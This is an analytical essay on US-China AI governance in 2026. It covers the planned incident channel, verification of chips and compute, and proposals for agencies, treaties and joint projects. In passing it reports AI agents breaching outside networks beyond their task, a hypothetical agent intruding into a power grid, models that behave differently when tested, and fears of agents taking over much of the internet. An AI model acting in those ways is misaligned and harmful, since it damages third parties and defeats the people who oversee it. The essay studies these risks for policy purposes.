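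Some of the missing details may exist in private. Publishing a threshold could help an attacker stay just below it, and governments have good reason to keep operators' names secret. But Washington and Moscow published the basic arrangements for the 1963 hotline and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, so governments don't have to hide which ministry answers a call.

The channel's purpose may also be too narrow. Bessent spoke of each government notifying the other about serious incidents involving its own models. That works when a government already knows what its country's AI has done. But in the attack on Hugging Face, the victim raised the alarm, and OpenAI learned later that its agents were responsible. If a Chinese company suffered a similar attack, the first useful message might be Beijing asking Washington whether an American model was responsible. Neither government has publicly promised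 to answer such a question, or to do so by a deadline.

### Why finance and trade officials lead the talks

Bessent and He already run the two countries' economic negotiations. The September meeting was the eighth round, so they had a working relationship and a regular reason to meet. They also have access to their leaders. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Bessent said Trump had directed the dialogue. Senior officials with access to the president may achieve more than specialists who have no influence in the White House.

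Because of their jobs, they could also reward cooperation on AI with a tariff cut or an investment licence, which two AI safety institutes could not offer.

But the same link makes the AI talks easier to interrupt. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. A government angry about tariffs could likewise cancel a meeting on AI. The Incidents at Sea talks were better protected from such disputes because naval officers ran them.

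The lead officials also control little of what the other side fears. Bessent doesn't command American cyber forces or decide which chips China can buy, and He Lifeng doesn't command the Chinese army. Even if they agreed on how to test a model, they could still need approval from several other departments before anyone shared a result.

The two countries' armed forces have separate ways to communicate. In 2008 the defence ministries agreed to set up a telephone link, and in September 2026 the militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. China's foreign ministry listed the 2026 agreement separately from the eight outcomes and did not connect it to the AI channel. After an intrusion by an AI agent, officials might not know at first whether they were dealing with a technical fault or a military operation, so they might not know which channel to use.

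Setting up a hotline does not guarantee that the other side will answer it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials have sometimes withheld such contact to show displeasure, whereas American officials tend to think it is most useful when relations are bad. A channel for AI incidents would need an understanding that both sides will keep using it during a dispute.

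The table applies the five questions to these arrangements, as far as public documents allow.

| Arrangement | Written mandate for stability during AI development? | Decisive states inside? | Information | Power to act | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | No; AI's risks and benefits | US and China, but not Russia | What each government chooses to share | No published power | Occasional meetings |
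| Incident channel | No; AI incidents | US and China, but not Russia | Depends partly on what companies tell their governments | Can pass on warnings | Possibly minutes, but unproven |
| US-China military lines | No; crises between armed forces | US and China, but not Russia | Military reports | Can pass messages to people who command forces | Minutes, if the other side answers |

### A hypothetical case: an AI agent enters a power company's network

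Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent on a Friday evening when a configuration error gives the agent access to the internet. It enters the network of a power company in eastern China while looking for a password it needs for its task. A warning would have to pass through seven steps:

1. **Someone notices the intrusion.** The American company might find it in its records, or the Chinese engineers might spot an unfamiliar login. OpenAI didn't discover its agent's June breach of an Australian government system until August. The summit texts name nobody who must look.
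2. **The company tells the US government.** It could call the FBI, the government's AI testing centre or a contact in the White House. Public documents name no office that receives reports for the channel.
3. **An official decides whether the incident is serious enough.** If the agent only read billing records, a warning might cause needless alarm. If it reached the controls of a substation, a day's delay could be disastrous. Public documents set no threshold and name nobody to apply one.
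4. **The American side sends the warning.** The Treasury leads the talks, but the State Department's risk reduction centre already exchanges messages about cyber incidents with Russia. Public documents name no sender.
5. **The Chinese side receives it.** He's office, the foreign ministry or the cyberspace regulator might take the message. It must then reach both the power company and the army. Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch got no further than Russia's foreign ministry. Public documents name no recipient and nobody to pass the message on.
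6. **Chinese officials decide whether to believe it.** The American company's logs would help, but they might reveal how its model works. The power company's logs might reveal its weaknesses, so both sides would have reason to hold something back. Public documents name nobody to compare the evidence.
7. **Both sides contain the damage.** The American company has to stop the agent and list every password it took. Beijing may also want proof that the agent has stopped, or compensation. Public documents name nobody to arrange this.

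In a quiet week, officials could improvise all seven steps. Bessent could call He, and the power company might change its passwords by Saturday night. But if a Chinese city lost power during a military exercise near Taiwan, the army would have to decide whether an attack had begun while American officials were still working out whom to call. Christopher LaRoche warns in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarised by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria for warnings and responses, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

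The secure channels that Altman requested at the Security Council would help a power company report an intrusion to its own government. The US and Chinese governments would still need a line between them to pass that report on.

The case would be harder if the agent used a Chinese model that anyone can download. An agent that broke into an American power company's network might run on Kimi K3.1 Pro, but its operator could be a criminal in a third country, and Beijing might know no more about the attack than Washington did. The published texts don't settle whether this would count as a Chinese incident, and an American official who saw a Chinese model's name in the logs could easily blame China by mistake.

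### Chip controls and accusations of copying

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The restrictions also covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The leaders still met and, by Bessent's account, agreed on human involvement in military action. This is some evidence that the two governments can discuss AI risks while they disagree over chip restrictions.

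Chip controls limit what the talks can achieve. The United States still lets China buy Nvidia's H200 with a licence, but nothing more advanced. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they wanted to build their own supply, and that they were probably many years behind. If he is right, the controls could hold China back for a long time. Comparing safety tests would do little to reassure a Chinese official who expects China to fall behind because of American policy.

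American officials see a different danger. Bessent told CNBC that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On this view, selling China better chips would make the United States less secure. The AI dialogue would have to address this disagreement to deal with the balance of power, but another department is responsible for the export controls. Lawder and Chiacu report that Bessent had disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, although Bessent played this down and said that everyone followed Trump's instructions.

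American companies also accuse Chinese developers of copying their models through distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and Anthropic made similar accusations against three Chinese companies in February 2026. These disputes complicate the exchange of testing methods, because a laboratory may have to share examples of its model's responses to show that a test works, and it may fear that a competitor will train on them.

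The accusations also affect how each side explains Chinese progress. In October, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (China Daily, 2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3% on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year. If American officials attribute much of that progress to copying, they have a reason to tighten controls whenever the gap narrows, and Chinese officials could then conclude that Washington will punish any Chinese success.

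Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, suggests addressing some of this mistrust by starting with "selective sharing", in which each side gives limited information about incidents and at first may discuss only what is already public. For example, American and Chinese specialists could work through the published records of the Hugging Face attack without revealing anything new about either country's models. They could at least learn whether both sides would classify the same event as serious.

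### A useful start, or too little?

Most analysts expect modest results and differ mainly over how much those results are worth. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, welcomed the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management. He saw this as an effort to make stability more durable and less dependent on the two leaders' personal relationship, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Chan thinks an official dialogue matters even if it achieves little at first, because Chinese participants need approval from the top before they can engage.

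Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another US think tank, thinks the best near-term result may be something between cooperation and unrestrained competition. He wants specialists to discuss technical problems, such as how to test a model that behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Laboratories in both countries face this problem, and they could make progress on it without accepting any limits on development.

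Sarah Kreps of Cornell University is more doubtful. She said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it very difficult to take "aggressive action together". James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, rejects arms control as a framework for now, saying the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations would need. He considers shared standards and guidelines more realistic.

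The Trump administration has set its own limit on the talks. After the two governments announced the dialogue, Kratsios repeated the objection to global governance that he had raised in the Security Council. This leaves room for an incident channel and exchanges of testing methods, but much less for inspectors or an agreed cap on what either country may build.

The optimists have the better case on incidents. Neither government wants to go to war over a runaway AI agent, so each benefits from honestly warning the other. The sceptics are more convincing about the balance of power, because a government that thinks it is winning has little reason to negotiate away its lead.

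Sheehan's hopes for the next round of talks are modest: a structured, continuing dialogue and a way for the two countries to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. Chan thinks both are feasible. Achieving both would make mistaken retaliation less likely, but neither country would have a guarantee about what the other would do with a large lead in AI.

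## Why do commentators say that nobody has the job, and are they right?

Commentators are right that no government has given any body the specific task of keeping relations between states stable while AI advances. But the UN Security Council and the American and Chinese leaders already have the authority to take on that task, and they have so far chosen not to take on the hardest parts of it.

### The argument step by step

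Put together from several authors, the argument has four premises:

1. Keeping relations between states stable while AI advances is a distinct task.
2. Existing bodies have mandates for parts of it.
3. No body answers for the whole.
4. Tasks that nobody answers for tend to go undone.

The conclusion is that the work will probably not get done unless governments make someone responsible for it.

Aarne and Petrie argue that the task is distinct from making models safe, because safe models would not stop one state from overtaking another. The historian Niall Ferguson reaches a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), a working paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford. He considers mass unemployment, a stock market crash and new weapons for criminals, but calls the geopolitical danger the most serious. He thinks Beijing's insecurity is rational because the United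 States will probably reach superintelligence first.

Few people dispute that existing mandates cover only part of the job. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, lists the UN, the OECD, the EU, the G20 and others as places where governments have sought common rules, and concludes that none has made substantial progress. But the paper covers AI governance in general, so it is only indirect evidence about who is responsible for the balance between states.

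Ferguson comes closest to saying that no one is responsible overall. He describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. He lists nine constraints on the AI race, including chips, electricity, skilled engineers and public hostility to data centres, and notes that US regulation is not among them. By contrast, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, every American nuclear utility joined an industry safety body. Rendall and colleagues add that procedures like those the superpowers developed over decades to manage nuclear risk are "still lacking" for AI more advanced than people.

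*Is Anyone in Control of AI?* (Rhodes, 2026) describes how AI companies and the government each treat the pace of AI development as someone else's responsibility. The companies say that only the government can slow them down, the government leaves the pace to the market, and both say that a race with China prevents them from stopping. Rhodes was a deputy national security adviser to President Barack Obama, so he knows how such decisions are made, but he is also a political opponent of the current administration.

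These authors give good evidence that frontier AI is lightly regulated, but less evidence about stability. Ferguson doesn't examine what the National Security Council or the UN Security Council could do, and he published in June 2026, before the United States and China agreed to set up the incident channel.

The fourth premise is the weakest. AIG's collapse supports it, and so does Wilkinson and colleagues' history, in which governments usually agree on rules after a disaster. The 1986 Chernobyl accident led to binding nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that waiting could be worse with AI, because governments may remain unsure about superintelligence until relations have broken down or someone has built a system that nobody can control.

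But giving a body responsibility doesn't ensure that the work gets done. The World Health Organization had the job of coordinating the response to COVID-19, but governments largely acted on their own. Washington and Moscow avoided nuclear war without putting anyone in charge of the whole relationship. A responsible body probably makes success more likely, but that isn't enough to show that governments must create one.

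### No mandate, no power or no will

Commentators who say that nobody has the job may mean that no institution has a mandate, that institutions have mandates but too little power, or that governments lack the will to use the institutions they have. If Chinese officials feared that American AI would soon be able to find their submarines, for example, each of these problems would lead to a different failure and need a different remedy.

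| Complaint | What happens to the Chinese concern | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No mandate | No office has the job of hearing it | Write the task into a law or a charter |
| No power | An office hears it but cannot check what American models can do | Provide money, experts and rights of inspection |
| No will | An office could arrange a check, but Washington refuses | Change what leaders gain or lose by cooperating |

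Misdiagnosing the problem would waste a lot of effort. Diplomats could spend years working on the charter of a new agency, and the US government could still refuse inspection. The UN's scientific panel could not study submarines even with twice the budget, because its mandate excludes military matters.

Wilkinson and colleagues offer evidence for all three complaints. On mandates, they want governments to give AI safety institutes a formal role in responding to crises, with agreed conditions for when that role begins, because the institutes now mostly advise and monitor. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) gives another example, the commitment that AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September, which leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports.

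Commentators compare budgets to argue that public bodies lack the power to do the job. They cite an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026. At that rate, the companies would spend in roughly two hours the £100 million that Britain initially committed to its AI institute over two years. Most regulators also can't force a developer to hand over its training data or the results of its safety tests. These limits matter much more for judging what a model can do than for passing on warnings, which takes a small staff and a secure line.

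The commentators' most discouraging evidence is about political will. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it sees little reason to accept international limits. They argue that China cannot accept rules that let outsiders examine confidential model weights and training. Ferguson says Washington has made "a conscious decision not to regulate AI", and he points to a March 2026 legislative framework in which the White House asked Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. An order Trump signed in June asks some companies to submit powerful models for government review 30 days before release, but the companies may decline.

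But governments can change their minds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that international regulation is "far from unrealistic" once the leading states understand the risks of a race. They think cooperation would reduce both the risk of a loss of control and the risk that a rival gains a decisive advantage. They also wrote *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* with a third author, so the two works are not independent.

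Ferguson thinks China has a particular reason to negotiate now, because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. He acknowledges that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up. If China acts only on self-interest, it seems more likely to follow the Soviet example, since an early agreement could make its disadvantage permanent. Beijing would probably want something in return for an early agreement, such as access to chips.

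### The reply that governments already have the job

The simplest objection is that people already have the job. The UN Charter makes the Security Council responsible for peace, whatever threatens it, and presidents are responsible for their countries' relations with rivals. A new body would have to get its authority from these same governments. If Trump and Xi don't want to discuss the balance of power in AI, they will not let a new body discuss it for them. They might even welcome a new committee because it would let them appear to be acting.

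Rhodes makes this objection when he calls the powerlessness of leaders "an illusion". He sees no shortage of ideas, since people have discussed standard safety tests, mandatory incident reports and clear prohibitions for years. The US-China talks also support the objection, because the two leaders started them without creating a new organisation.

This is a convincing account of who could act, but it leaves out the work that someone has to do before leaders take an interest. Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used mainly in cooling. An American-led draft agreement to phase them down was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it, and it helped them agree faster when they became willing in 2016. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly told anyone to prepare a similar draft on the balance of power in AI, so if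 a future summit created an opening, the two leaders might have nothing ready to sign.

### The case for several bodies

Some analysts agree that no single body has the job and think none should. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that AI will be governed by a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions, none of which has authority over the others. Climate policy works this way, with UN treaties, a scientific panel, development banks, special funds and networks of cities.

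The paper lists three advantages. Different institutions can work on different problems at once, each can have the members its problem requires, and governments can make progress without a treaty, which might take years to negotiate. These advantages do help stability. A hotline for incident warnings needs only two governments, nuclear questions need Russia as well, and testing standards need many countries and the companies that build the models. A single body with all these members might move only as fast as the most reluctant one.

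The Carnegie Endowment also describes two drawbacks. With no one coordinating them, institutions can leave gaps or duplicate one another's work. Governments can also choose whichever forum suits them or set up a rival one, which Carnegie expects particularly between the United States and China. It cites cyberspace as a warning of how badly disagreement among major powers can fragment the rules. The rules for AI may be fragmenting too. China has founded its World AI Cooperation Organization, while the United States leads Pax Silica, a partnership that Wilkinson and colleagues describe as built on economic advantage and secure supply chains.

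The lack of a coordinator is the more serious problem for stability. Suppose that in one month the Pentagon starts using AI to track ships, the Commerce Department tightens its chip rules and an American company announces a large jump in capabilities. Each decision might be defensible, and officials might discuss each in a different forum. Beijing would see all three together and might conclude that the United States was preparing for a confrontation. AIG's regulators failed in a similar way because none of them looked at the company as a whole.

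So the regime-complex view is a good argument against one large agency, but someone still needs to assess the combined effects. That could be a fairly small job. A few officials in each government might track what their country is doing in AI and consider how it would look to the other government.

### Could a central body do harm?

The Trump administration mainly worries that oversight would make the United States lose its lead. Ferguson recounts that in May 2026 Trump postponed an earlier version of the June order because he didn't want to "get in the way of" American leadership over China. Critics could also argue that an international body would need detailed information about an American model to judge whether it threatened stability, and that the body's Chinese members could use this information to catch up. Any member could delay a system that might also help to find new medicines.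 States would compete for control of the body, as they already do in increasingly bitter elections for the leadership of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency whose work includes internet rules.

A central body could also protect today's leading companies if they were the only ones that could afford to comply with its rules. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) urges readers to take Anthropic's warnings seriously, but not to use them as an excuse to entrench American laboratories or escalate rivalry with Beijing. Nabil advises the UN not to create an overly broad AI agency without a specific mandate.

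These are good reasons not to give one organisation power over all of AI, but they hardly apply to an office that exchanges warnings or compares published evidence about what models can do. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers have handled thousands of notices about missiles without slowing anyone's nuclear power programme. Leaving things as they are also entrenches the companies that already lead, because they will keep making most of the decisions.

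### Does treating AI as a security matter feed the rivalry?

Another objection is that a body in charge of "stability" would treat AI as a matter of national security, which could worsen the rivalry it was meant to calm. Political scientists call turning an issue into a security matter "securitisation". *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) explains that, in this theory, an issue becomes a security matter when someone persuades others that it threatens their survival and justifies extraordinary measures, so security is not an objective condition.

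In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as people. The commission proposed this extraordinary measure because it treated AI development as a contest for survival. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials who equate AI leadership with national security create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". A three-month delay for testing, which would be routine for a chatbot, looks reckless if national survival depends on the product.

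A Chinese scholar made a related complaint in the state-run Global Times in 2024, accusing "certain countries" of obstructing joint governance of military AI through "pan-securitization", the practice of treating too many issues as security threats. But *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* finds that China, like the United States and the EU, also presents AI as a threat. The three respond differently, and China does so through state regulation meant to protect social stability and national development.

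Security language can also help governments cooperate. *Nathan Sears*, a tribute to a political scientist who studied threats to humanity, calls securitisation dangerous but possibly necessary to motivate international action. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, help explain how it can be both dangerous and useful. They analysed 25 statements by government agencies, technical organisations and the media, and found two ways of talking about AI. One names adversaries and justifies exceptional measures, while the other describes risks and favours prevention through normal regulation.

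The effect therefore seems to depend on what officials say the danger is. Warning that China might build superintelligence first gives their own side a reason to hurry, while warning that a runaway agent could black out a city in either country gives both sides a reason to set up a channel for warning each other. Aschenbrenner doubts that leaders can separate the two dangers, because a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear losing control of it will also see that military predominance is at stake. He is right that a change of wording can't make a lead less valuable. But Washington and Beijing agreed to set up the incident channel while competing over chips, so they can separate the two dangers to some extent.

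### What is missing for each part of the work

None of the three complaints fits the whole task. Each of the five functions of a responsible body lacks something different:

| Function | What is mainly missing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing capabilities | Mandate | US agencies study rivals for America's benefit, and the UN panel must avoid military questions |
| Reassuring rivals | Will | Trump and Xi could discuss the balance of power, but neither government's announcement mentions it |
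| Passing on warnings | Detailed mandate | The two governments agreed on a channel but have named no office to run it |
| Agreeing limits | Will, then power | Washington rejects global controls, and inspectors would lack reliable tests |
| Responding to breaches | Power | The United States and China can each veto Security Council measures against themselves |

The claim that no body has a mandate is therefore most useful when applied to modest tasks. Washington and Beijing could name the offices that send and receive warnings without giving up any advantage. They could also ask a few specialists to compare what each side believes about the other's AI. A new mandate would do much less to provide reassurance or set limits, because the leading state would have to give up something significant.

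Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis might create the missing will. They draw on the 2008 financial crisis, a large cyberattack in 2017 and the pandemic to conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when it harms all the major powers, institutions already exist to respond, experts agree on what happened, and someone has recognised authority to act. Three cases are too few to prove this, but the conditions are plausible.

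An AI failure that froze payments in both New York and Shanghai might meet all four conditions. Both countries would lose money, and their financial regulators already work together. But if an American model learned to find Chinese submarines, only China would be harmed, and the evidence would be secret. American officials might not regard it as a crisis, while Chinese commanders would have to decide what to do about their submarines.

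## Would an international agency, a treaty or a joint project do the job?

An agency, a treaty or a joint project could each do part of the job. But the versions governments are most likely to accept leave China out, so they would do little about China's fear of falling behind. Most of these versions also rely on penalties that would hurt a small country much more than the United States, the country whose lead worries others.

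### The four models of 2023

Eleven researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities started much of this debate. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described four bodies that governments could create:

- **Commission on Frontier AI**: experts from many countries would assess AI's benefits and risks, as the UN's climate panel does for global warming.
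- **Advanced AI Governance Organization**: it would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they did.
- **Frontier AI Collaborative**: governments and companies would jointly build or buy advanced AI and share it with countries that lack it.
- **AI Safety Project**: leading researchers would work together on making AI reliable, using models and computing power from the main developers.

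Ho and colleagues also judged which of eight functions would help manage geopolitical risks. They gave a clear "yes" only to checking compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. They gave a "maybe" to developing frontier AI together and widening access to it, and a "no" to safety research, scientific consensus, standard-setting and help with applying standards.

Since then, governments have mostly built bodies for the functions that got a "no". The UN's scientific panel closely resembles the proposed commission, and the network of testing institutes works on shared methods. Governments probably found these bodies easier to agree on because they don't change the balance of power between states.

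Checks on compliance vary in how intrusive they are. Under the Paris climate agreement, countries report on themselves. The international bodies for aviation and shipping check whether each country has good rules, and the IAEA sends inspectors into nuclear plants. A country that failed an AI check might lose access to advanced models or computing power. Other countries could also refuse to import its AI, much as they can keep out aircraft from countries without international safety certification.

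Those penalties would be effective against a country that depends on foreign AI, but the United States and China build their own. Ho and colleagues also expected it to be very difficult to monitor compliance "across major geopolitical divides".

The Frontier AI Collaborative would do more for a state that had fallen behind, because that state could still use a good shared model. In the earlier example of two states dividing a prize, this would keep the declining state's chance of winning a future war from falling as far. But a model powerful enough to do this would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and each new member would give thieves another place to steal it from.

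### An inspection agency and a chip treaty

Belfield (2024) worked out four designs in more detail in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The designs build on one another, and each rewards participants mainly with access to advanced chips.

| Design | Who joins | What someone inspects | What happens to a cheat | Effect on the fear of falling behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
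| Domestic regulation | Each government, for its own companies | Plans for training, security, data centres and test results | The regulator halts the training or cuts off the company's chips | Small, unless rivals can see the findings |
| International AI Agency | Probably US allies, without China | Companies and data centres, at first remotely | Chip-making countries stop supplying it | Small for a country outside |
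| Secure Chips Agreement | Chip-making countries and those that pass the agency's checks | Where advanced chips go | Members stop exporting to it until it complies | Falls if China can earn access to better chips, otherwise grows |
| US-led allied project | The United States, its allies and their companies | The project's own training and tests | Largely unspecified | Probably grows |

Domestic regulation would apply only to the largest training runs, those using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Belfield took this threshold from rules of the time. A company planning such a run would first notify the government and assess the risks. Later it might need permission to start the run, as it would for a rocket launch, and to release the finished model.

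The agency would compare these national systems and check that no country was undercutting the rest. Like the IAEA, it would also help members benefit from the technology. Belfield thought including China would reduce the temptation to cut corners, but expected three obstacles: general hostility between the United States and China, Chinese anger over chip controls, and Western fear of spying. The agency would probably consist of American allies, so it could not tell the US government what Chinese laboratories were doing or reassure the Chinese government about American ones.

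The Secure Chips Agreement would let the agency penalize countries that fail inspection by having their supply of advanced AI chips cut off. A few governments could enforce this, because companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control most of the supply chain. Stockpiling would be difficult because the chips go out of date within a few years. The agreement would not restrict ordinary computing, since it covers fewer than one in 400,000 chips.

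Belfield modelled the chip agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives China a privileged place as a recognised nuclear power. Under the chip agreement, China would instead have to earn a certificate from a group of its rivals.

Belfield replied that export controls already shut China out, so an agreement would at least offer it a way back in. That argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now. By Bessent's account, Chinese companies have ordered few of the chips that Washington lets them buy, and China loses less by staying out of an agreement as it makes more of its own chips.

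A bigger difficulty is that the penalty hardly applies to the United States. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory stop supplying American companies that broke the rules, but Belfield himself doubts that East Asian allies could manage without American protection against China. The agreement could therefore keep a third country from becoming a haven for unsafe AI, but it would do little to stop the United States, the leader in AI, from breaking the rules.

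### How inspectors could check

A frontier data centre is hard to hide. Belfield estimated that by 2030 the largest training run could need 5 gigawatts, roughly what a city of a million people uses. Satellites can photograph a site that size without anyone's permission, as they did missile sites during the Cold War.

A registry would also count the chips inside data centres. Each advanced chip would have its own number, and companies would report every sale or transfer. Auditors could then visit randomly selected suppliers and data centres. Belfield thought six companies could supply enough information to begin: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. None of them is Chinese, so their reports would miss chips designed and made in China.

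Inspectors could check a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded message. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 km there and back, and the chip is no more than 600 km away. An owner who delayed the reply could only make the chip seem farther away than it is, not closer.

A chip's location does not show what it is being used for. Under one proposal, an auditor would send puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a late answer would suggest that a chip was busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn nothing about the content of the work, which protects trade secrets but also means that the auditor could not tell whether a chip was being used to develop medicines or to detect submarines.

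Aarne and Petrie propose putting a small security processor beside each AI chip, in a casing that disables the device if someone tampers with it. The processor could prove what the chip had done and enforce rules on what it may do next.

Rival governments would have to trust this processor, and they have reason to be wary because some people suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if the two sides could not agree on a design, each could supply its own processor. Every output would pass through both, and the device would lock if their results differed. One side's casing could fit inside the other's. Security that adds 5% to the cost of a chip might then add 10%, which Aarne and Petrie think buyers could afford.

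Someone could still tamper with chips at the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart and testing about one finished device in every 1,000. If a cheat had hidden *n* bad chips among the good ones, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

| Hidden bad chips | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | about 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | more than 99% |

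Belfield's estimates suggest that a model of GPT-4's generation needed about 10,000 advanced chips and the next generation about 100,000, so anyone who tried to build a secret frontier data centre from doctored chips would almost certainly be caught. But Aarne and Petrie point out that a thief might need only one compromised device to get a powerful model out of the system, and these tests would nearly always miss it.

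Hardware checks also become somewhat less effective as AI research improves. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a given standard falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train in 2026 would cost $1 million in 2030, and its developer might not need a data centre large enough to attract attention. A threshold of 10²⁶ calculations chosen in 2024 could already miss some frontier models. Belfield acknowledged that large improvements in training methods would weaken the case for all four designs.

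The methods are at very different stages:

| Method | What it can show | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | That a very large data centre exists | Governments can use it without a treaty |
| Chip registry | Who holds how many advanced chips | Export licences record some sales, but Washington and Beijing share no registry |
| Evaluators inside companies | How a company trains, tests and guards its models | Anthropic has begun, voluntarily |
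| Puzzles for random chips | Whether a chip is busy with unreported work | A proposal that no treaty uses |
| Security processors | What a chip has done and which rules it must obey | Commercial security chips exist, but rival states have agreed no design |

An agreement signed this winter could therefore rely on rough counts of large data centres, but not on proof of what happened inside them.

### Promises about sovereignty and nuclear deterrents

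A sovereignty guarantee is a promise not to use a lead in AI against other states or their nuclear deterrents. It is hard to believe because the leading state could break it later. Security processors might help because the leading state could install them and accept their rules while its rival was still strong enough to insist on it.

If Washington and Beijing agreed to keep AI that hunts for each other's missile submarines out of large data centres, programmers would have to turn that promise into a rule a chip could apply. The same image analysis might find whales, fishing boats or a submarine's wake, so the rule would either block useful work or be easy to evade, depending on how strict it was. A navy could also run a trained model on a few unregistered chips, since using a model takes much less hardware than training one.

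A government that wanted to break out on a large scale would have to remove the processors from many chips or build new chips without them. Either would take time, and the other side's intelligence agencies would be looking for signs. Even a few months' warning would let the weaker state disperse its launchers or drop its own commitments. So the hardware could make a breakout slower and easier to detect, but it would fall far short of making one impossible.

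A balance-of-power guarantee might be easier to check if it limited each side's computing power, because inspectors could count chips without asking what each one was for. Such a limit would also address the fear of falling behind more directly. But nothing in the US government's public position suggests that it would hold back or share what American companies build.

A treaty could go further and prohibit superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely. If the checks on compliance worked, neither country would have to worry that the other would build it first. The United States would have to give up its lead, and both countries would forgo any medicines or wealth the technology might have brought. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

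### A joint project, with or without China

At CERN, a laboratory near Geneva, European countries share particle accelerators that would strain any one country's budget. Members of a "CERN for AI" would share data centres in the same way. If the United States and China both belonged and did all their most advanced work there, neither would have to guess what the other's best model could do.

Each member of a joint project could still take home what it had learned and improve on it in secret. CERN's research has little military use, whereas a frontier model might help to design weapons or break into networks. Belfield concludes that a joint American and Chinese project is "neither feasible nor desirable", mainly because of spying. A narrower project on safety research might be easier, though it would not change who was ahead. Ho and colleagues suggest that its members could study older models,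 which are less sensitive.

Belfield prefers a project led by the United States, with its allies and the main Western companies as partners. It would resemble the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which allies paid part of the cost and received the aircraft on different terms. The data centres would be in the United States, under American security. Allies could object or leave, but the US government would make the decisions. After a trial, the project would gradually absorb the largest private training runs by getting the newest chips first.

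Belfield compares the allied project with leaving the work to companies or to one government, and ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding a race, but last for feasibility. The argument about peace addresses the fear of surprise attack. A president could not easily plan to use advanced AI against China in secret if officials in London, Tokyo and Paris all knew what the project was building. Members would also have to tell one another when each training run would start and how much computing power it would use, and they could pass some of this information to Beijing.

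But the same project would give its members what Belfield calls a clear lead over every rival, and Katzke and Futerman think such a lead might drive China to attack. Belfield's list of allies also includes Taiwan, and Beijing would probably see Taiwan's membership as a provocation whatever the project's purpose.

The best defence of an allied project without China is that China is already excluded, since American companies lead and American rules limit its access to chips. An allied project that invited Chinese inspectors could improve on that. Belfield suggests notices, redacted test results and eventually inspections, but places agreements with adversaries in the fifth and last phase. For stability, those agreements should probably come first, because China would have much less to bargain with once the project had absorbed its competitors.

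### Proposals to slow AI down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, took up the idea in September. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody intended. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

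1. Every frontier company would give independent evaluators the access of an employee, as bank supervisors sometimes have.
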